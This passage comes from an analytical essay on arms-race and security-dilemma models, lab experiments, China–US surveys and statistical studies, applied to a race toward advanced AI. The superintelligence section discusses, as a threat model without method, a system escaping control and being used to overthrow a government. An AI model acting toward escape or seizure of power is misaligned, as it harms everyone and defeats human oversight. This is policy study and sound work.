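When trust is only 1/4, the range is 0.5 to 1. The range narrows and shifts down as trust falls, but it never disappears, which is the basis for Kydd's claim that security-seeking states can always find some way to reassure each other.

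A leap makes this much harder. If either side now loses 4 when exploited, the range of workable stakes for the first step, at a trust level of 3/7, shrinks to between about 0.32 and 0.46. A security-seeking state will no longer take a first step with the same stakes as the second. If only the state that has fallen behind faces the larger loss, no single level of stakes works. That state can risk a joint step of at most 0.46, while an expansionist leader, whose own loss is still 1, will fake restraint at anything below 0.86. The leader might get around this by conceding more than it asks for in return, but this version of the game leaves out that option.

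The range can also disappear simply because governments cannot always adjust the size of a concession. A country can scrap ten missiles out of a thousand, but a month's pause in training an advanced AI model may prove almost nothing, while a year's pause may let the rival take the lead.

### Doubt about the technology itself

In Kydd's model, states know what kind of contest they are in and are uncertain only about each other. After a leap, they may also be unsure whether attack has become easier. Acharya and Ramsay (2013), in *The Calculus of the Security Dilemma*, show how damaging even a little of this uncertainty can be. In their model, each side gets a slightly inaccurate private estimate of the offence–defence balance. If offence has the advantage, each side does better by arming, whatever its rival does. If defence has the advantage, each side prefers not to arm as long as the other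 doesn't.

A state arms if its estimate clearly favours offence. A state whose estimate is slightly more favourable to defence can see that defence may have the advantage, but it arms too, because there is a fair chance that its rival's estimate clearly favours offence. A state with a still more favourable estimate arms because its rival may be in that second position, and the same reasoning applies to each more favourable estimate after that. As a result, both sides arm even when they are certain that defence has the advantage and that the other side knows it.

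The result holds only if arming is the safer choice. In the simplest versions of the model, the worked example falls just short of this condition before the leap, when the threshold is exactly 1/2, and meets it comfortably once the loss is 4. Diplomacy often does not help. The outcome stays the same if one side can send messages that don't directly affect its own payoff, and under some conditions even if both sides can.

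Yoder and Haynes reply that this does not refute Kydd, because the model allows only talk that requires no sacrifice, while he relies on acts that do. Few leaders reason through ten layers of belief about beliefs, and Acharya and Ramsay offer the chain as a metaphor for leaders' suspicions about how others see them. But its first links are realistic enough. A government that thinks AI favours defence may still arm because its rival might have read a more alarming assessment.

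### Traps and cycles of mistrust

Acemoglu and Wolitzky model two states that meet repeatedly and take turns moving first. The state that moves second occasionally mistakes the other's restraint for arming. Each state cares only about the current round.

Two security-seeking states are certain to reach peace eventually if both can see when one has misread the other. The misread state understands why its rival has turned hostile and keeps holding back until the rival reads it correctly.

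A government usually cannot tell how its rival has interpreted its actions, so one early misreading can do permanent damage. Suppose the chance of a misreading is one in ten, with the original payoffs and trust of 0.6. State A holds back, but state B thinks it saw A arm. B's trust drops to 0.13, and it arms on its own turn. A does not know that B misread it. B might be expansionist, B might be reacting to something it thinks A did, or A might be misreading B. Weighing these possibilities leaves A's trust at 0.22, below the level of about 0.37 it would need to move first with restraint. So A arms, B sees the arming it expected, and neither state tries restraint again.

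In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, conflict comes in cycles if each generation knows only the other side's latest move. People eventually realise that a long conflict could easily have started by accident, so they can infer little about the other side from it, and someone risks a peaceful move. Acemoglu and Wolitzky compare this with Colombia, where Liberals and Conservatives alternated between civil war and peace from the 1850s. Hardliners there arranged the power-sharing agreement of 1957.

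Clearer information reduces conflict less than one would expect. With the example's numbers and a one-in-ten chance of misreading, a fresh start comes every 5 rounds, and at least one side is arming about 26 per cent of the time. If misreadings become ten times rarer, quarrels start less often, but each looks like much stronger evidence of bad intent, so a fresh start comes only every 42 rounds and at least one side is still arming about 19 per cent of the time. Kydd had expected tragic spirals between security-seeking states to be a small share of all conflicts, especially as information improved, but Acemoglu and Wolitzky show that this need not hold once the game is repeated. They find that conflict fades away if mistrust falls along with misreading. Better spying on a rival's laboratories would not be enough to achieve this, and a government would gain more if it also knew what its rival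 believes it has seen.

### The deterrence model as a game

Game theorists have given the deterrence model less attention, as Kydd (2000) observed in *Arms races and arms control* before modeling what he called the hawk perspective. In his account, races come from a real conflict of interest and from doubt about which side can bear the cost. Reassurance would not end such a race, since neither side is mistaken about what the other wants. Evidence that one side cannot keep up might end it. On this view, a state that holds back to look friendly may instead look poor or weary of the race.

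Acemoglu and Wolitzky model deterrence as a game between an attacker and a defender. In this example, the attacker has the expansionist's payoffs from the two-round game: 2 for an unresisted attack, 1 for peace, 0 for a resisted attack, and −1 if it behaves peacefully and the defender retaliates by mistake. The defender has the security-seeking state's payoffs. If the defender sees every move correctly, the attacker stays peaceful because it knows an attack will meet resistance. The attacker attacks if the defender can see nothing.

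In between, both sides have to be unpredictable. If the defender always retaliated, attacks would stop, every alarm would then be false, and the defender would stop retaliating. Poorer information leads to both more attacks and more retaliation. When peaceful conduct has a one-in-ten chance of looking like an attack, the attacker attacks 9 per cent of the time and the defender retaliates against 56 per cent of apparent attacks. If the chance of a false alarm doubles, the figures rise to 17 and 63 per cent.

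If the defender's loss from an unanswered attack rises from 1 to 4, as it did after the leap earlier, attacks fall from 9 per cent to about 2 per cent, because the defender needs less evidence before it acts and the attacker knows this. In the spiral game, the same change made two states that wanted peace more likely to arm against each other. A government that does not know which game it is in therefore cannot tell whether its heightened alertness does good or harm.

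The game assumes that both sides know each other's preferences and that the defender wants to respond to an attack, so it cannot test Van Evera's central claim that concessions make an aggressor think the other side is weak. It supports the narrower claim that an expansionist state presses harder when its moves are difficult to see.

When an attacker can choose how much to encroach and the defender sees the amount only roughly, the attacker gets almost no credit for taking slightly less, so it takes as much as it can. The strategist Thomas Schelling proposed tripwires, lines that trigger a response when crossed. According to Acemoglu and Wolitzky, tripwires can work between patient states if the worst violations stand out clearly and both sides can see the evidence. If the evidence is private, the defender is tempted to let a violation pass, and the tripwire no longer deters violations. A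 limit on AI capabilities that one side checks by secret intelligence would have this weakness.

In these models, states make one decision at a time, but real arsenals accumulate. Fearon (2011), in *Arming and Arms Races*, models two states that know each other's motives and can build every year and attack at any time. They choose what to do, whereas the states in Lewis Richardson's early equations react automatically. Two equally matched states build until neither could win by getting one step ahead, and then stop. If an attacker needs three times the defender's forces to win, each state builds once. If it needs one and a half times the defender's forces, each builds three times, and if it needs only a tenth more than the defender, each builds eleven times. Poor monitoring also lengthens the race, because a state can get further ahead before the other notices. In this model, a long build-up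 is better evidence about the technology than about fear or ambition.

When one state in Fearon's model is greedy and the other wants only security, the security-seeking state arms more on average. It builds to prevent an attack, while the greedy state has no reason to build a large force that it won't be able to use. Anyone who assumed that the state with more arms was the more aggressive one would get this case backwards.

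Balsgaard (2016), in *Arms Races and War*, finds a reason for firmness within the spiral model. In his one-round spiral game, a larger share of states that never arm makes peace more likely, but in the repeated game it makes peace less likely. Aggressive states in the repeated game hold back partly because they fear setting off an arms race, and a rival that will never arm removes that fear. This result counts against unconditional restraint, but not against restraint that a state would withdraw if exploited.

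### Models of a race to superintelligence

Some recent models apply these games to superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks. They add a danger absent from the older models, that the winner might lose control of its AI, with ruinous results for both sides.

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) grant the premises of the case for racing to build superintelligence: the first state to build it gains a decisive military advantage, and states are rational, well informed and concerned above all with survival. They argue that, even on these premises, a race is dangerous in three ways. First, a rival that expects to end up at the winner's mercy has reason to attack the project before it is finished. Second, a system able to defeat a great power's armed forces would be catastrophic if it escaped control, and the rapid progress needed to gain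 such a lead leaves little time to learn how to control it. Third, whoever commanded the system could use it to overthrow their own government.

They conclude that the race is a trust dilemma like the worked example, in which each side would prefer to hold back if the other does, and not a prisoner's dilemma, in which each would race regardless. Their illustrative payoffs are 10 each for mutual restraint, 1 each for a race, 2 for racing alone and 0 for holding back alone. With these numbers, a state should hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will. This is why they think inspections that are far from perfect could still be good enough.

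The threshold is low because the payoffs favour restraint. A state that is left behind scores only one point less than if both had raced, which is hard to reconcile with the premise that the loser is at the winner's mercy. Lowering the payoff for being left behind from 0 to −10 raises the necessary trust from 11 per cent to 58.

Another of Katzke and Futerman's examples sets an even higher bar for restraint. Suppose the United States sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of a superintelligence it builds, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if it does not. If it regards defeat and loss of control as equally bad, it builds. It would hold back only if it were at least 90 per cent sure that China would too. Katzke and Futerman use the example to show how a security-minded state could race despite the danger of losing control, so their case for restraint depends on the other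 two dangers, war and the concentration of power. War is the weaker argument of the two, since the RAND essay on stability and Rendall and colleagues both doubted that either country would attack the other's AI projects.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model two states that each choose whether to race or pause. Racing is faster, but if the racer wins, there is a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe for everyone, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers. The harm from losing control is an explicit variable, measured relative to the benefit of a safe win, which is set at 1. The other variables are the gap between the two states, how much the winner gains over the loser, and how uncertain the technology is.

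These values determine which of four worlds the states are in. In "preemption", both race. In "trust", each will pause if the other does. In "safe harmony", each pauses regardless of what the other does. In "subversion", the leader pauses because it is likely to win anyway and fears catastrophe, while the state behind races to catch up.

In one setting the paper maps, two evenly matched states compete, the winner takes everything, and there is little technical uncertainty. The formulas in the paper's appendix put the boundary between preemption and trust at a cost of about 1.6, and the boundary between trust and safe harmony at about 8.9. If the loser still gets 30 per cent of the benefits, the first boundary falls to about 0.8. Sharing the gains of AI widely would therefore make a pause easier to agree on, whatever anyone believes about catastrophe.

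In the winner-takes-all setting, a cost of 0 means that losing control is as bad as total defeat, which is how Katzke and Futerman's security-minded states rank the two. At that cost, both states race. A pause makes sense only to leaders who think losing control is considerably worse than losing to the rival. At a cost above 8.9 in this setting, even an expansionist government would pause, so the rival's motives no longer matter, and neither does the choice between the spiral and deterrence models.

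The results from Kydd, Acemoglu and Wolitzky, and Fearon do not depend on any belief about losing control, but the moratorium in Roussel and colleagues' model depends almost entirely on both governments fearing it. The model assigns both states the same harm from losing control, though its formulas can be applied to each separately. If one government puts the harm at 5 and the other at 0, the sceptical government races. The worried one races too, because a harm of 5 is enough to make it pause alongside its rival but not alone.

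Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived harm from losing control of AI is rising. Their evidence, mostly from 2023 to 2025, consists of open letters from researchers, polls of Americans, an executive order by President Biden, the international AI safety summits and the government institutes that followed. It shows that the worry has spread well beyond specialists, but it doesn't measure whether leaders in Washington or Beijing consider losing control of AI several times worse than losing the race.

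## Experiments, surveys and wargames

In a laboratory, the experimenter decides whether a rival wants only security, which nobody can be certain of in the real world. Yoder and Haynes used this advantage to test Kydd's theory of reassurance. They recruited 321 people, almost all undergraduates, to play his two-round game for money at Purdue University.

A computer paired the players at random and assigned each one a type, either security-seeking or expansionist. The earlier example's payoffs of 2, 1, 0 and −1 became $1, 67 cents, 33 cents and nothing. Players knew their own type and the chance that their partner was security-seeking, which was one in three, one in two or two in three. The first round's stakes ranged from one-fifth to twice those of the second. Between rounds, players saw what their partner had done and guessed the partner's type, earning 50 cents if they were right. Each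 session repeated the game 24 to 43 times with new pairings. The sessions produced 8,046 observations in total.

Restraint worked as a signal in the way Kydd predicted. When the first round was worth a fifth of the second, security-seeking players made fewer than 60 per cent of the restrained moves, so restraint was weak evidence of good intentions. When the first round was worth twice the second, they made nearly 85 per cent of those moves. Players trusted restraint more when the first-round stakes were higher. Two security-seeking players were most likely to end in mutual restraint when those stakes were moderate.

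Pairs of security-seeking players both held back in the second round far less often than the model predicts. In 14 of the 18 combinations of trust and stakes, the model has them always doing so. With all levels of trust combined, the highest rate was just over 40 per cent. Even with trust at two in three, the rate never rose above 54 per cent.

Low trust also led to more conflict than Kydd's theory predicts. With trust at one in three, first-round stakes of 0.8 or 1 should have let security-seeking players recognise each other every time. Instead, they ended up in conflict 60 to 80 per cent of the time at stakes between 0.4 and 1. The theory can partly account for this, because low trust narrows the range of workable stakes and people who calculate imprecisely will miss it more often. But the result still counts against Kydd's claim that reassurance is always possible. Yoder and Haynes had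 also made the test more favourable to cooperation by adding the higher levels of trust after trial sessions at one in three produced very little cooperation.

Some of the shortfall could be sensible caution, because restraint earns less if other players arm without good reason. To allow for this, Yoder and Haynes identified the conditions in which restraint still earned more than arming, given how people actually played. In those conditions, security-seeking players armed in the first round 43.4 per cent of the time. In one such condition, with trust at two in three and stakes of 0.6, first-round restraint was worth 91 cents on average and arming 65 cents. The players who armed guessed their partner's type correctly 65 per cent of the time, against 79 per cent for those who held back, and they gave a partner less credit for restraint.

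Offensive realists hold that a state can never be confident about another's intentions and has to assume the worst. Rosato (2026), in *Competition Under the Security Dilemma*, is similarly pessimistic, arguing that great powers are always in a security dilemma, which almost invariably makes them compete. Yoder and Haynes found that some players assumed the worst but many did not, although all faced the same incentives. They conclude that worst-case thinking is a trait of particular people rather than something the situation forces on everyone. If so, a government's response to a rival's technological leap may depend a good deal on who is in office.

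The direction of these effects is more likely to carry over to governments than the exact rates. Officials may reason more carefully than students, and they deal with the same rival for years. But the players knew the payoffs and odds exactly, which no government does. The experiment also held the relative loss from misplaced trust constant, whereas a technological leap would raise it.

### How Chinese and Americans read the same act

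The players at Purdue did not represent countries and had no history with each other. Joshua Kertzer, Ryan Brutger and Kai Quek instead studied the Chinese and American publics, whose countries do have a history, in matched survey experiments published in 2024 as *Perspective Taking and Security Dilemma Thinking*. They tested whether people attributed their own side's actions to defensive motives and the other side's to offensive ones. One scenario was set in the South China Sea and the other in Hawaii.

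Both publics showed the asymmetry, and Chinese respondents viewed American intentions much more negatively than Americans viewed Chinese ones. Butterfield described this misperception, and Van Evera blamed it for many spirals. The two publics' opposite accounts of the same act cannot both be wholly right, but a survey cannot show which is wrong. It therefore establishes that one ingredient of a spiral is present, but not that either government wants only security.

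The researchers also asked some respondents to consider the other side's perceptions before choosing a response to a conciliatory move. This made Americans more willing to reciprocate but Chinese respondents more inclined to escalate. According to *Perceiving a Competitor* (Abbe 2026), a US Army War College monograph, the Chinese respondents took the move as a sign of weakness. An abstract on the *Faculty members* page of the University of Hong Kong, where Quek teaches, says that taking the other side's perspective can backfire when people feel that their identity and goals are under threat. Someone who already believes that Washington wants to hold China down will probably imagine an American planner with that goal and treat a concession as a tactical retreat.

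The Chinese respondents fit neither model neatly. They saw their own country as acting defensively, as the spiral model predicts of a rival, but they answered restraint with pressure, as the deterrence model predicts. So even proof that a rival is frightened would not show that restraint will calm it.

By contrast, *Patriotism or Pressure?* (2025), a preprint that reanalyses data from experiments in the two countries, reports that taking the other side's view reduced support for escalation. It also reports that nationalism was consistently associated with hawkish opinions, most strongly among people who saw hostile motives on the other side. The evidence that both publics think in this lopsided way is therefore firmer than the evidence about the effect of asking them to take the other side's view.

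Kertzer, Brutger and Quek collected their data in 2016, and Abbe suspects that Americans would now react more like the Chinese respondents. The share of Americans who called China an enemy peaked at 42 per cent in 2024. The share who view China favourably rose from 14 per cent in 2023 to 27 per cent in 2026, but 71 per cent still view it unfavourably.

Newer surveys give little reason to expect the problem to fade. *How Intractable is Security Dilemma Thinking?* (Bell and Quek 2025) reports parallel experiments run in both countries in early 2020 and again in mid-2023. Participants were prompted to think about four things that theorists expect to ease the security dilemma: the difference between offensive and defensive weapons, economic ties, nuclear weapons, and the fact that each side's fears increase the other's. None of the prompts readily reduced perceived threat.

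This result weakens the case for reassurance by argument. It weakens Jervis's claims about distinguishability less, because they concern the forces themselves, which a questionnaire prompt does not change. A respondent who believes that the rival's weapons are offensive could accept that the distinction between offensive and defensive weapons matters and still feel no safer.

Public opinion can also make it harder for a threat to work. Quek and Alastair Iain Johnston tested how people in China would judge a leader who made concessions in a territorial dispute. According to HKU's summary of the 2015 experiment, approval rose if the leader cited the harm conflict would do to China's development, accepted United Nations mediation or appealed to China's peaceful identity. It fell below the baseline, especially among nationalists and hawks, if the leader backed down in the face of American military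 threats. If Chinese leaders feel bound by public opinion, a threat could persuade them that going further is dangerous but also make it harder for them to back down.

### Why it is hard to see what frightens a rival

Governments have often been advised to look at a dispute from the other side's perspective. *Perspective Taking Through Partisan Eyes*, by Casler and Groves, describes how this advice informed the foreign policy of the last two Democratic administrations in the United States. In their experiment, taking the other side's perspective made people more cooperative only if they had particular partisan leanings.

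One reason for such uneven results is that people can try hard to understand a fear and still get it wrong. Landau-Wells (2024) tested this in *Effort versus accuracy* with 839 Americans and two domestic issues, climate change and illegal immigration. Half rated an issue on nine kinds of harm, such as physical injury or financial loss. The other half guessed how people who worried about it would answer. Landau-Wells counted a guess as accurate if it fell within the plausible range of worried people's answers, and compared the guesses with 500 sets of random responses.

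Only people who considered the issue dangerous themselves guessed correctly more often than chance. The rest were right less often than random guessing would have been, although their wrong guesses were closer to the correct answer. Landau-Wells infers that they were trying but misunderstood the people they were thinking about. Asking them to consider the worried people's emotions first did not help, and shared party or ideology mattered less than a shared sense of danger.

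The task was easy by diplomatic standards, since nobody was lying and the people being judged were not enemies. An official who regards a measure as harmless is in the same position as the guessers who did worst. This would help explain why Acheson misjudged China in 1950, even if he had thought about China's point of view.

Abbe describes a "perspective paradox" in which competition makes it more important to understand the other side accurately but also brings out the biases that prevent this. In one study that Abbe cites, students in Zhejiang province played a game in which they could send money to a partner. Imagining the partner's point of view led them to send more when the game was cooperative and less when it was competitive. Other researchers found that competition made people who had taken an opponent's perspective more willing to deceive, because they expected the opponent to act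 selfishly.

These studies also complicate the cultural explanation that takes up much of Abbe's monograph. Abbe reviews evidence that East Asians adopt another person's viewpoint more easily than Westerners do. In one experiment, participants had to move objects in a grid on the instructions of someone who could not see all of them. About 65 per cent of the Americans moved a wrong object or had to ask for clarification, but only one Chinese participant did. (A later comparison of British and Taiwanese adults found similar biases in both groups.) Yet in the 2016 surveys, the Chinese respondents judged the other side more harshly. Working out what someone else can see is evidently a different skill from judging fairly what a rival power wants, and existing distrust may matter more than either.

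Abbe advises relying less on imagination and more on gathering information. The monograph recommends language study, time among foreign armed forces, and routine checks in which planners write down their assumptions and look for evidence against them. It also recommends slowing decisions down, which is harder after a leap if a government thinks its chance to respond is closing.

### Power, haste and the sense of threat

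A build-up meant to make a state feel safer may make its leaders feel more threatened. Pomeroy (2025) argues in *The Damocles Delusion* that feeling powerful makes leaders rely more on instinct, and that instinct tends to exaggerate threats.

The experiments are unusually relevant to technological leaps. In July 2021, Pomeroy asked 880 adults in Beijing to imagine leading a country whose neighbour would have its first nuclear bomb within six months. Everyone read that the neighbour had a 10 per cent chance of eventually using the bomb against them. Some led a country much more powerful than the neighbour, with a 90 per cent chance of destroying the nuclear programme if they attacked. Others led a country of similar strength, with a 10 per cent chance of destroying it. The powerful group rated the threat about 0.25 points higher on a scale from 0 to 10 than the other group did, and the effect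 was larger among people who already thought other countries had aggressive intentions towards China.

A 2024 version with 1,434 American adults added a weak country whose attack had a 5 per cent chance of success. Participants leading the powerful country were more inclined than those leading the weak one to think the neighbour had aggressive intentions, by 0.24 points on a seven-point scale. They also supported attacking the nuclear sites more strongly, by 1.21 points on a ten-point scale.

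The rise in support for an attack need not reflect instinctive thinking, since a cool-headed strategist would also be more willing to support an attack that will probably succeed. Two of Pomeroy's measures of instinctive thinking have the same problem. They asked whether the situation was urgent and whether risky action now was better than losses later, and both beliefs are reasonable if a good opportunity is about to disappear. The rise in perceived hostility is harder to explain this way, since the neighbour's intentions should not depend on how well an attack would work, but it is also much smaller than the rise in support.

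Pomeroy then looked for the same pattern in a 2020 survey of 245 members of the Russian elite. Those who thought Russia had grown stronger were more likely to see the United States, NATO expansion and Ukraine as threats. Each one-point rise on Pomeroy's index of Russian power was associated with roughly double the odds of calling the United States a threat. The analysis controls for membership in the ruling party, but people who accept the Kremlin's account of a resurgent Russia may also accept its account of a hostile West, whether or not they belong to the party.

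Pomeroy analysed 300 volumes of American diplomatic documents from 1945 to 1988, mostly internal and totalling 142 million words, using a statistical model that places words close together if they tend to appear in similar contexts. Words describing a threat from the Soviet Union, China or the Viet Cong were closer to words for American strength than to words for American weakness. At a National Security Council meeting in 1970, for instance, President Nixon called the United States the strongest nation in the world, while an official listed the ways in which Soviet missiles might endanger it. However, the vocabulary of strength included forms of "able" and "capable", which officials use when they discuss almost any military problem, so the pattern may partly reflect how people write about defence.

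Some earlier experiments also conflict with Pomeroy's findings. One found that people on the stronger side perceived less military threat, and another found that the military balance had no effect on support for aggression. But the different methods in *The Damocles Delusion* produce consistent results, which cast doubt on the assumption that a state will relax after making a leap. If Pomeroy is right, the leading state and the one behind it could both become more afraid, for different reasons.

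Haste may push people towards firmness as well. In *Shooting from the Hip*, Brian Rathbun, Pomeroy and Kertzer argue that the deterrence model is the intuitive one and that careful thought tends to favour diplomacy. They support this with an experiment on time pressure, a survey of thinking styles, an analysis of Cold War documents and a case study of Ronald Reagan. They think the intuition evolved because standing firm often worked, so they do not treat it as foolish. Still, a leader who feels sure within an hour that a rival respects only strength may be relying more on reflex than on a judgement about that rival.

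### Committees and officials

Making decisions in groups, as governments usually do, may not correct one person's instinct. In three large experiments published in 2022, Kertzer and colleagues found that groups were just as prone as individuals to several biases that favour hawkish choices, such as taking bigger risks to avoid a loss. It made little difference whether the group had a leader, and diverse groups did no better than uniform ones.

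*Diplomacy by Committee* (2025), a later experiment by Carly Wayne, Kertzer and colleagues, examined how groups judge an adversary's resolve, meaning its willingness to stand firm. Groups started with higher estimates than individuals did and revised them less when given new information. A small group's first impressions may therefore influence its judgment more than any later signal, including a costly one.

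This finding has mixed implications for the deterrence model. If a rival's leadership starts with a high opinion of the other side's resolve, it is less likely to mistake one act of restraint for weakness. If it starts with a low opinion, it will be slow to believe a warning, which is how Van Evera's version of the model ends in war. Slow learning would also hamper the kind of reassurance Kydd describes. But the experiment measured beliefs about resolve, and a committee might revise its beliefs about motives at a different rate.

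In an experiment reported in 2018, Keren Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Jonathan Renshon found that members of the Israeli parliament took costly signals as evidence of resolve. How much they believed the signals depended on their general outlook on foreign policy, not on their military or political experience. In a 2016 experiment, Quek found that determined players were more willing to pay to show their resolve, but the players who saw them pay did not give way as expected.

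Officials may resemble other people more than critics of these experiments assume. Kertzer compared 162 pairs of results from experiments on both political elites and the public, and concluded that scholars overstate the differences between the two groups. Yoder and Haynes, however, cite a study in which students and military officers differed significantly in how they gathered information and made decisions.

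Unlike students in a laboratory, officials also have careers to protect. For *Under Pressure*, Cerny and Truex (2024) interviewed more than 50 American foreign policy professionals and surveyed nearly 500 about China. Their views were more varied than talk of a Washington consensus suggests, but many described "groupthink" or "hawkflation", a pressure to sound tougher. A build-up that follows such a debate may partly reflect this pressure, as well as fear of China.

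### Simulated races and wargames

Unlike surveys, which record a reaction to a single event, games let players respond to each other over a series of moves. Abbe describes a Canadian study in which pairs of people negotiated face to face through several rounds of a simulated arms race, each trying to do as well as possible for their own side. Pairs in which both players were good at seeing the other's perspective had more peaceful outcomes and larger joint gains, while pairs in which both were high in empathy, meaning they shared the other's feelings, had fewer peaceful outcomes.

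This result is more hopeful than those of the surveys, perhaps because the players could talk and correct their guesses. But it is only a correlation, and people who are good at seeing another's perspective may be better negotiators in other ways. The players were also strangers in one room, without most of the hostility that Chinese and American respondents brought to the questionnaire.

Quek has used laboratory games to separate two causes of war that a leap might set off. One is private information, where each side knows something about its own strength that the other does not. The other is the commitment problem, the situation discussed earlier in which a declining state's rival cannot reliably promise not to exploit its future strength. In *Rationalist Experiments on War* (2015), the commitment problem sharply increased conflict, and once power was shifting, private information made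 no significant difference. This suggests that better intelligence would not remove a declining state's reason to fight.

In another of Quek's experiments, pairs of players who each had a nuclear option mostly stayed at peace, even though striking first gave an advantage. Adding more players made participants much more willing to use the nuclear option. The spiral and deterrence models both describe a contest between two states, so they may understate the danger if several governments come within reach of the same technology.

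A wargame can include more of what these experiments leave out, such as a sudden breakthrough, unreliable intelligence and advisers who disagree. Teams play the governments, and umpires decide what their moves achieve. But each game produces only one outcome, which the participants' personalities may have shaped, and a handful of games cannot show how often governments would choose restraint. The designers also decide how powerful the new technology is and, if they control the rival, what it wants. In that case, if a team holds back and the rival attacks, the attack may result from the instructions the designers wrote for the rival.

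## Statistical studies of arms races

Historians have recorded enough real rivalries for researchers to compare them statistically. Researchers have used these records to study whether states generally arm in reaction to each other, and whether doing so leads to war.

### Richardson's equations

Lewis Fry Richardson, a Quaker physicist, began writing equations for the causes of war while serving in an ambulance unit in the First World War. His arms race model became widely known only in 1960, seven years after his death, with the publication of *Arms and Insecurity*. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, gives it as two equations:

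dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

- *x* and *y* are the levels of arms held by state A and state B, and dx/dt and dy/dt are the rates at which those levels change.
- *k* and *l* measure how strongly each state reacts to the other's arms.
- *a* and *b* measure "fatigue", the drag that the cost of existing arms puts on further arming.
- *g* and *h* measure "grievance", which covers every reason to arm that does not depend on the other side's arms. They are negative for a contented state.

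Neither side's arms change at the balance point, so setting both rates of change to zero gives x₀ = (bg + kh)/(ab − kl) and y₀ = (lg + ah)/(ab − kl). When *X* and *Y* are each side's distance from that point, the grievances cancel out, leaving dX/dt = kY − aX and dY/dt = lX − bY. If a disturbance grows or shrinks at a steady rate *r*, then (r + a)(r + b) = kl, or equivalently r² + (a + b)r + (ab − kl) = 0.

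This equation has two solutions, which add up to −(a + b) and multiply to ab − kl. If ab > kl, both are negative and any disturbance dies away. If ab < kl, one is positive and the disturbance grows. One extra unit of arms on side A eventually leads B to add l/b units, and each of those leads A to add k/a. The race calms down if a full round of reactions to one extra unit adds less than one unit, as in Jervis's example of the state that needs only fifty cents to offset each dollar.

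A leap can be treated as a sudden jump in *x*. Suppose both states start with arms of 10 and A's jump to 20. In both examples below, *a* and *b* are 0.5. In the calm example, *k* and *l* are 0.3 and both states have grievances of 2. In the runaway example, *k* and *l* are 0.7 and both states are contented, with grievances of −2.

| Years after the leap | Calm: A | Calm: B | Runaway: A | Runaway: B |
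| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 20 | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| 1 | 16.3 | 11.8 | 17.6 | 14.6 |
| 2 | 14.4 | 12.3 | 17.9 | 17.0 |
| 5 | 11.9 | 11.7 | 23.6 | 23.6 |
| 10 | 10.7 | 10.7 | 46.9 | 46.9 |

The contented states end up in an arms race while the aggrieved ones do not, which is a clear example of the spiral model. Richardson suspected such races were common. According to *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology*, a set of lecture notes from Florida State University, he thought much of what people blamed on aggressive intentions was defensiveness.

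A technological leap may not fade as the arms in the calm example do. Fatigue describes the burden of keeping up an army or a fleet, but a state that has learned to build something new still knows how to build it when money is tight. If A's level stays at 20 in the calm example, B settles at 16 instead of returning to 10.

Richardson also tried a version in which each state reacts to the gap between the two sides' arms rather than to the other's total. That version always stabilizes, so he concluded that rivalry alone could not explain arms races, although he had no doubt it played some part. Smith describes a more serious difficulty, which Dagobert Brito and Michael Intriligator raised in 1999. The equations assume that each addition to a state's arms yields no greater return than the last. If a technology brings increasing returns, there can be several balance points, and arms control might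 move both sides from a high one to a low one. The leader's advantage also reinforces itself, which gives the others a reason to try a different technology.

The deterrence model implies that a rival arms more when the other side arms less. This would make *l* negative, whereas Richardson took both *k* and *l* to be positive. If only *l* is negative, *kl* is negative too, so *ab* is always larger and the arms race never escalates without limit. A's restraint tempts B to build, A rearms in reply, and B eases off. A large *h* might instead represent an expansionist state that arms whatever the other side does, but it would not capture the claim that restraint encourages the state's ambition.

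### Do states react to each other?

Richardson tested his model on the years before the First World War, treating France and Russia as one side and Germany and Austria-Hungary as the other. Their combined defence budgets rose from £199 million in 1909 to £289 million in 1913. He assumed that the two sides had the same coefficients, so the yearly increase should rise in a straight line with the total. The figures fit a straight line very closely, and its slope implied that *k* exceeded *a* by about 0.73 a year, well inside the runaway range.

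Richardson's line rested on only four points, however, and Smith explains that even a perfect fit would prove little, because budgets also grow exponentially if each country's arms industry pushes them up for its own reasons, or if both countries are responding to a third. The coefficients are also ambiguous. What Richardson called fatigue could equally be bureaucratic inertia, or the speed at which a government moves towards a target it has already chosen.

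Later researchers estimated the equations to check whether one country's spending helped to predict the other's. Smith reports that most reviews of this work found limited evidence of a stable reaction. Spending by India and Pakistan from 1962 to 1997 was among the closer fits to a Richardson process, but the pattern seems to have broken down around the time both openly became nuclear powers. Results also varied with the exchange rate, the measure of spending and the form of the equation, so a researcher who tried enough versions could usually find one that confirmed what they already believed.

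States can react to each other even when an equation with fixed coefficients fails to describe their behaviour, because governments can change the rules by which they react. Before 1914, for example, Britain had a policy of keeping a fleet as large as the next two combined. This was a very clear reaction rule, but an equation based on it would fail if the government changed the rule, even if every decision was still a response to a rival.

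### Do arms races lead to war?

Richardson noted that historians mentioned an arms race before only 10 of the 84 wars between 1820 and 1929. In 1979 Michael Wallace reported a far stronger connection. For each dispute between great powers, he multiplied the two sides' rates of military growth beforehand, which gave a high score only if both were arming quickly. War followed 23 of the 28 disputes that came after an arms race (82 per cent), but only 3 of the other 71 (4 per cent).

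Critics soon found that Wallace's formula could count a build-up by one side as a race, and nobody could reproduce his scores. He had also split the world wars into separate disputes between pairs of countries, so most of his evidence came from those two wars. Paul Diehl recoded the data in 1983. In one version of his count, war followed 3 of 13 arms races (23 per cent) and 9 of 73 other disputes (12 per cent), a difference that could easily be due to chance.

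With only 13 arms races, though, Diehl would have had trouble detecting anything but a very large effect. In 1997, Susan Sample combined the rival measures of arms races with the rival lists of disputes and found a positive, statistically significant connection between arms races and war in every combination. When she applied Diehl's measure to 257 disputes, 14 of the 53 that followed an arms race ended in war (26 per cent), compared with 17 of the other 204 (8 per cent). Disputes that followed an arms race were therefore about three times as likely to end in war, but nearly three-quarters of them did not, and more than half of the wars had no arms race before them.

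All three studies began with disputes, which biased them against finding deterrence, because a build-up that deterred a rival from starting a dispute would never enter the data. Gibler, Rider and Hutchison (2005), in *Taking Arms Against a Sea of Troubles*, therefore identified arms races without reference to disputes, among pairs of states that were strategic rivals at some time between 1816 and 1993. They found 71 races, which are listed in peacesciencer, a software package for conflict data. Arms races made both disputes and wars more likely, and there was no sign that they deterred either. The result held in a statistical model that treats the start of a dispute and its escalation as separate steps, which they used to allow for the possibility that hostility was causing both the arming and the war.

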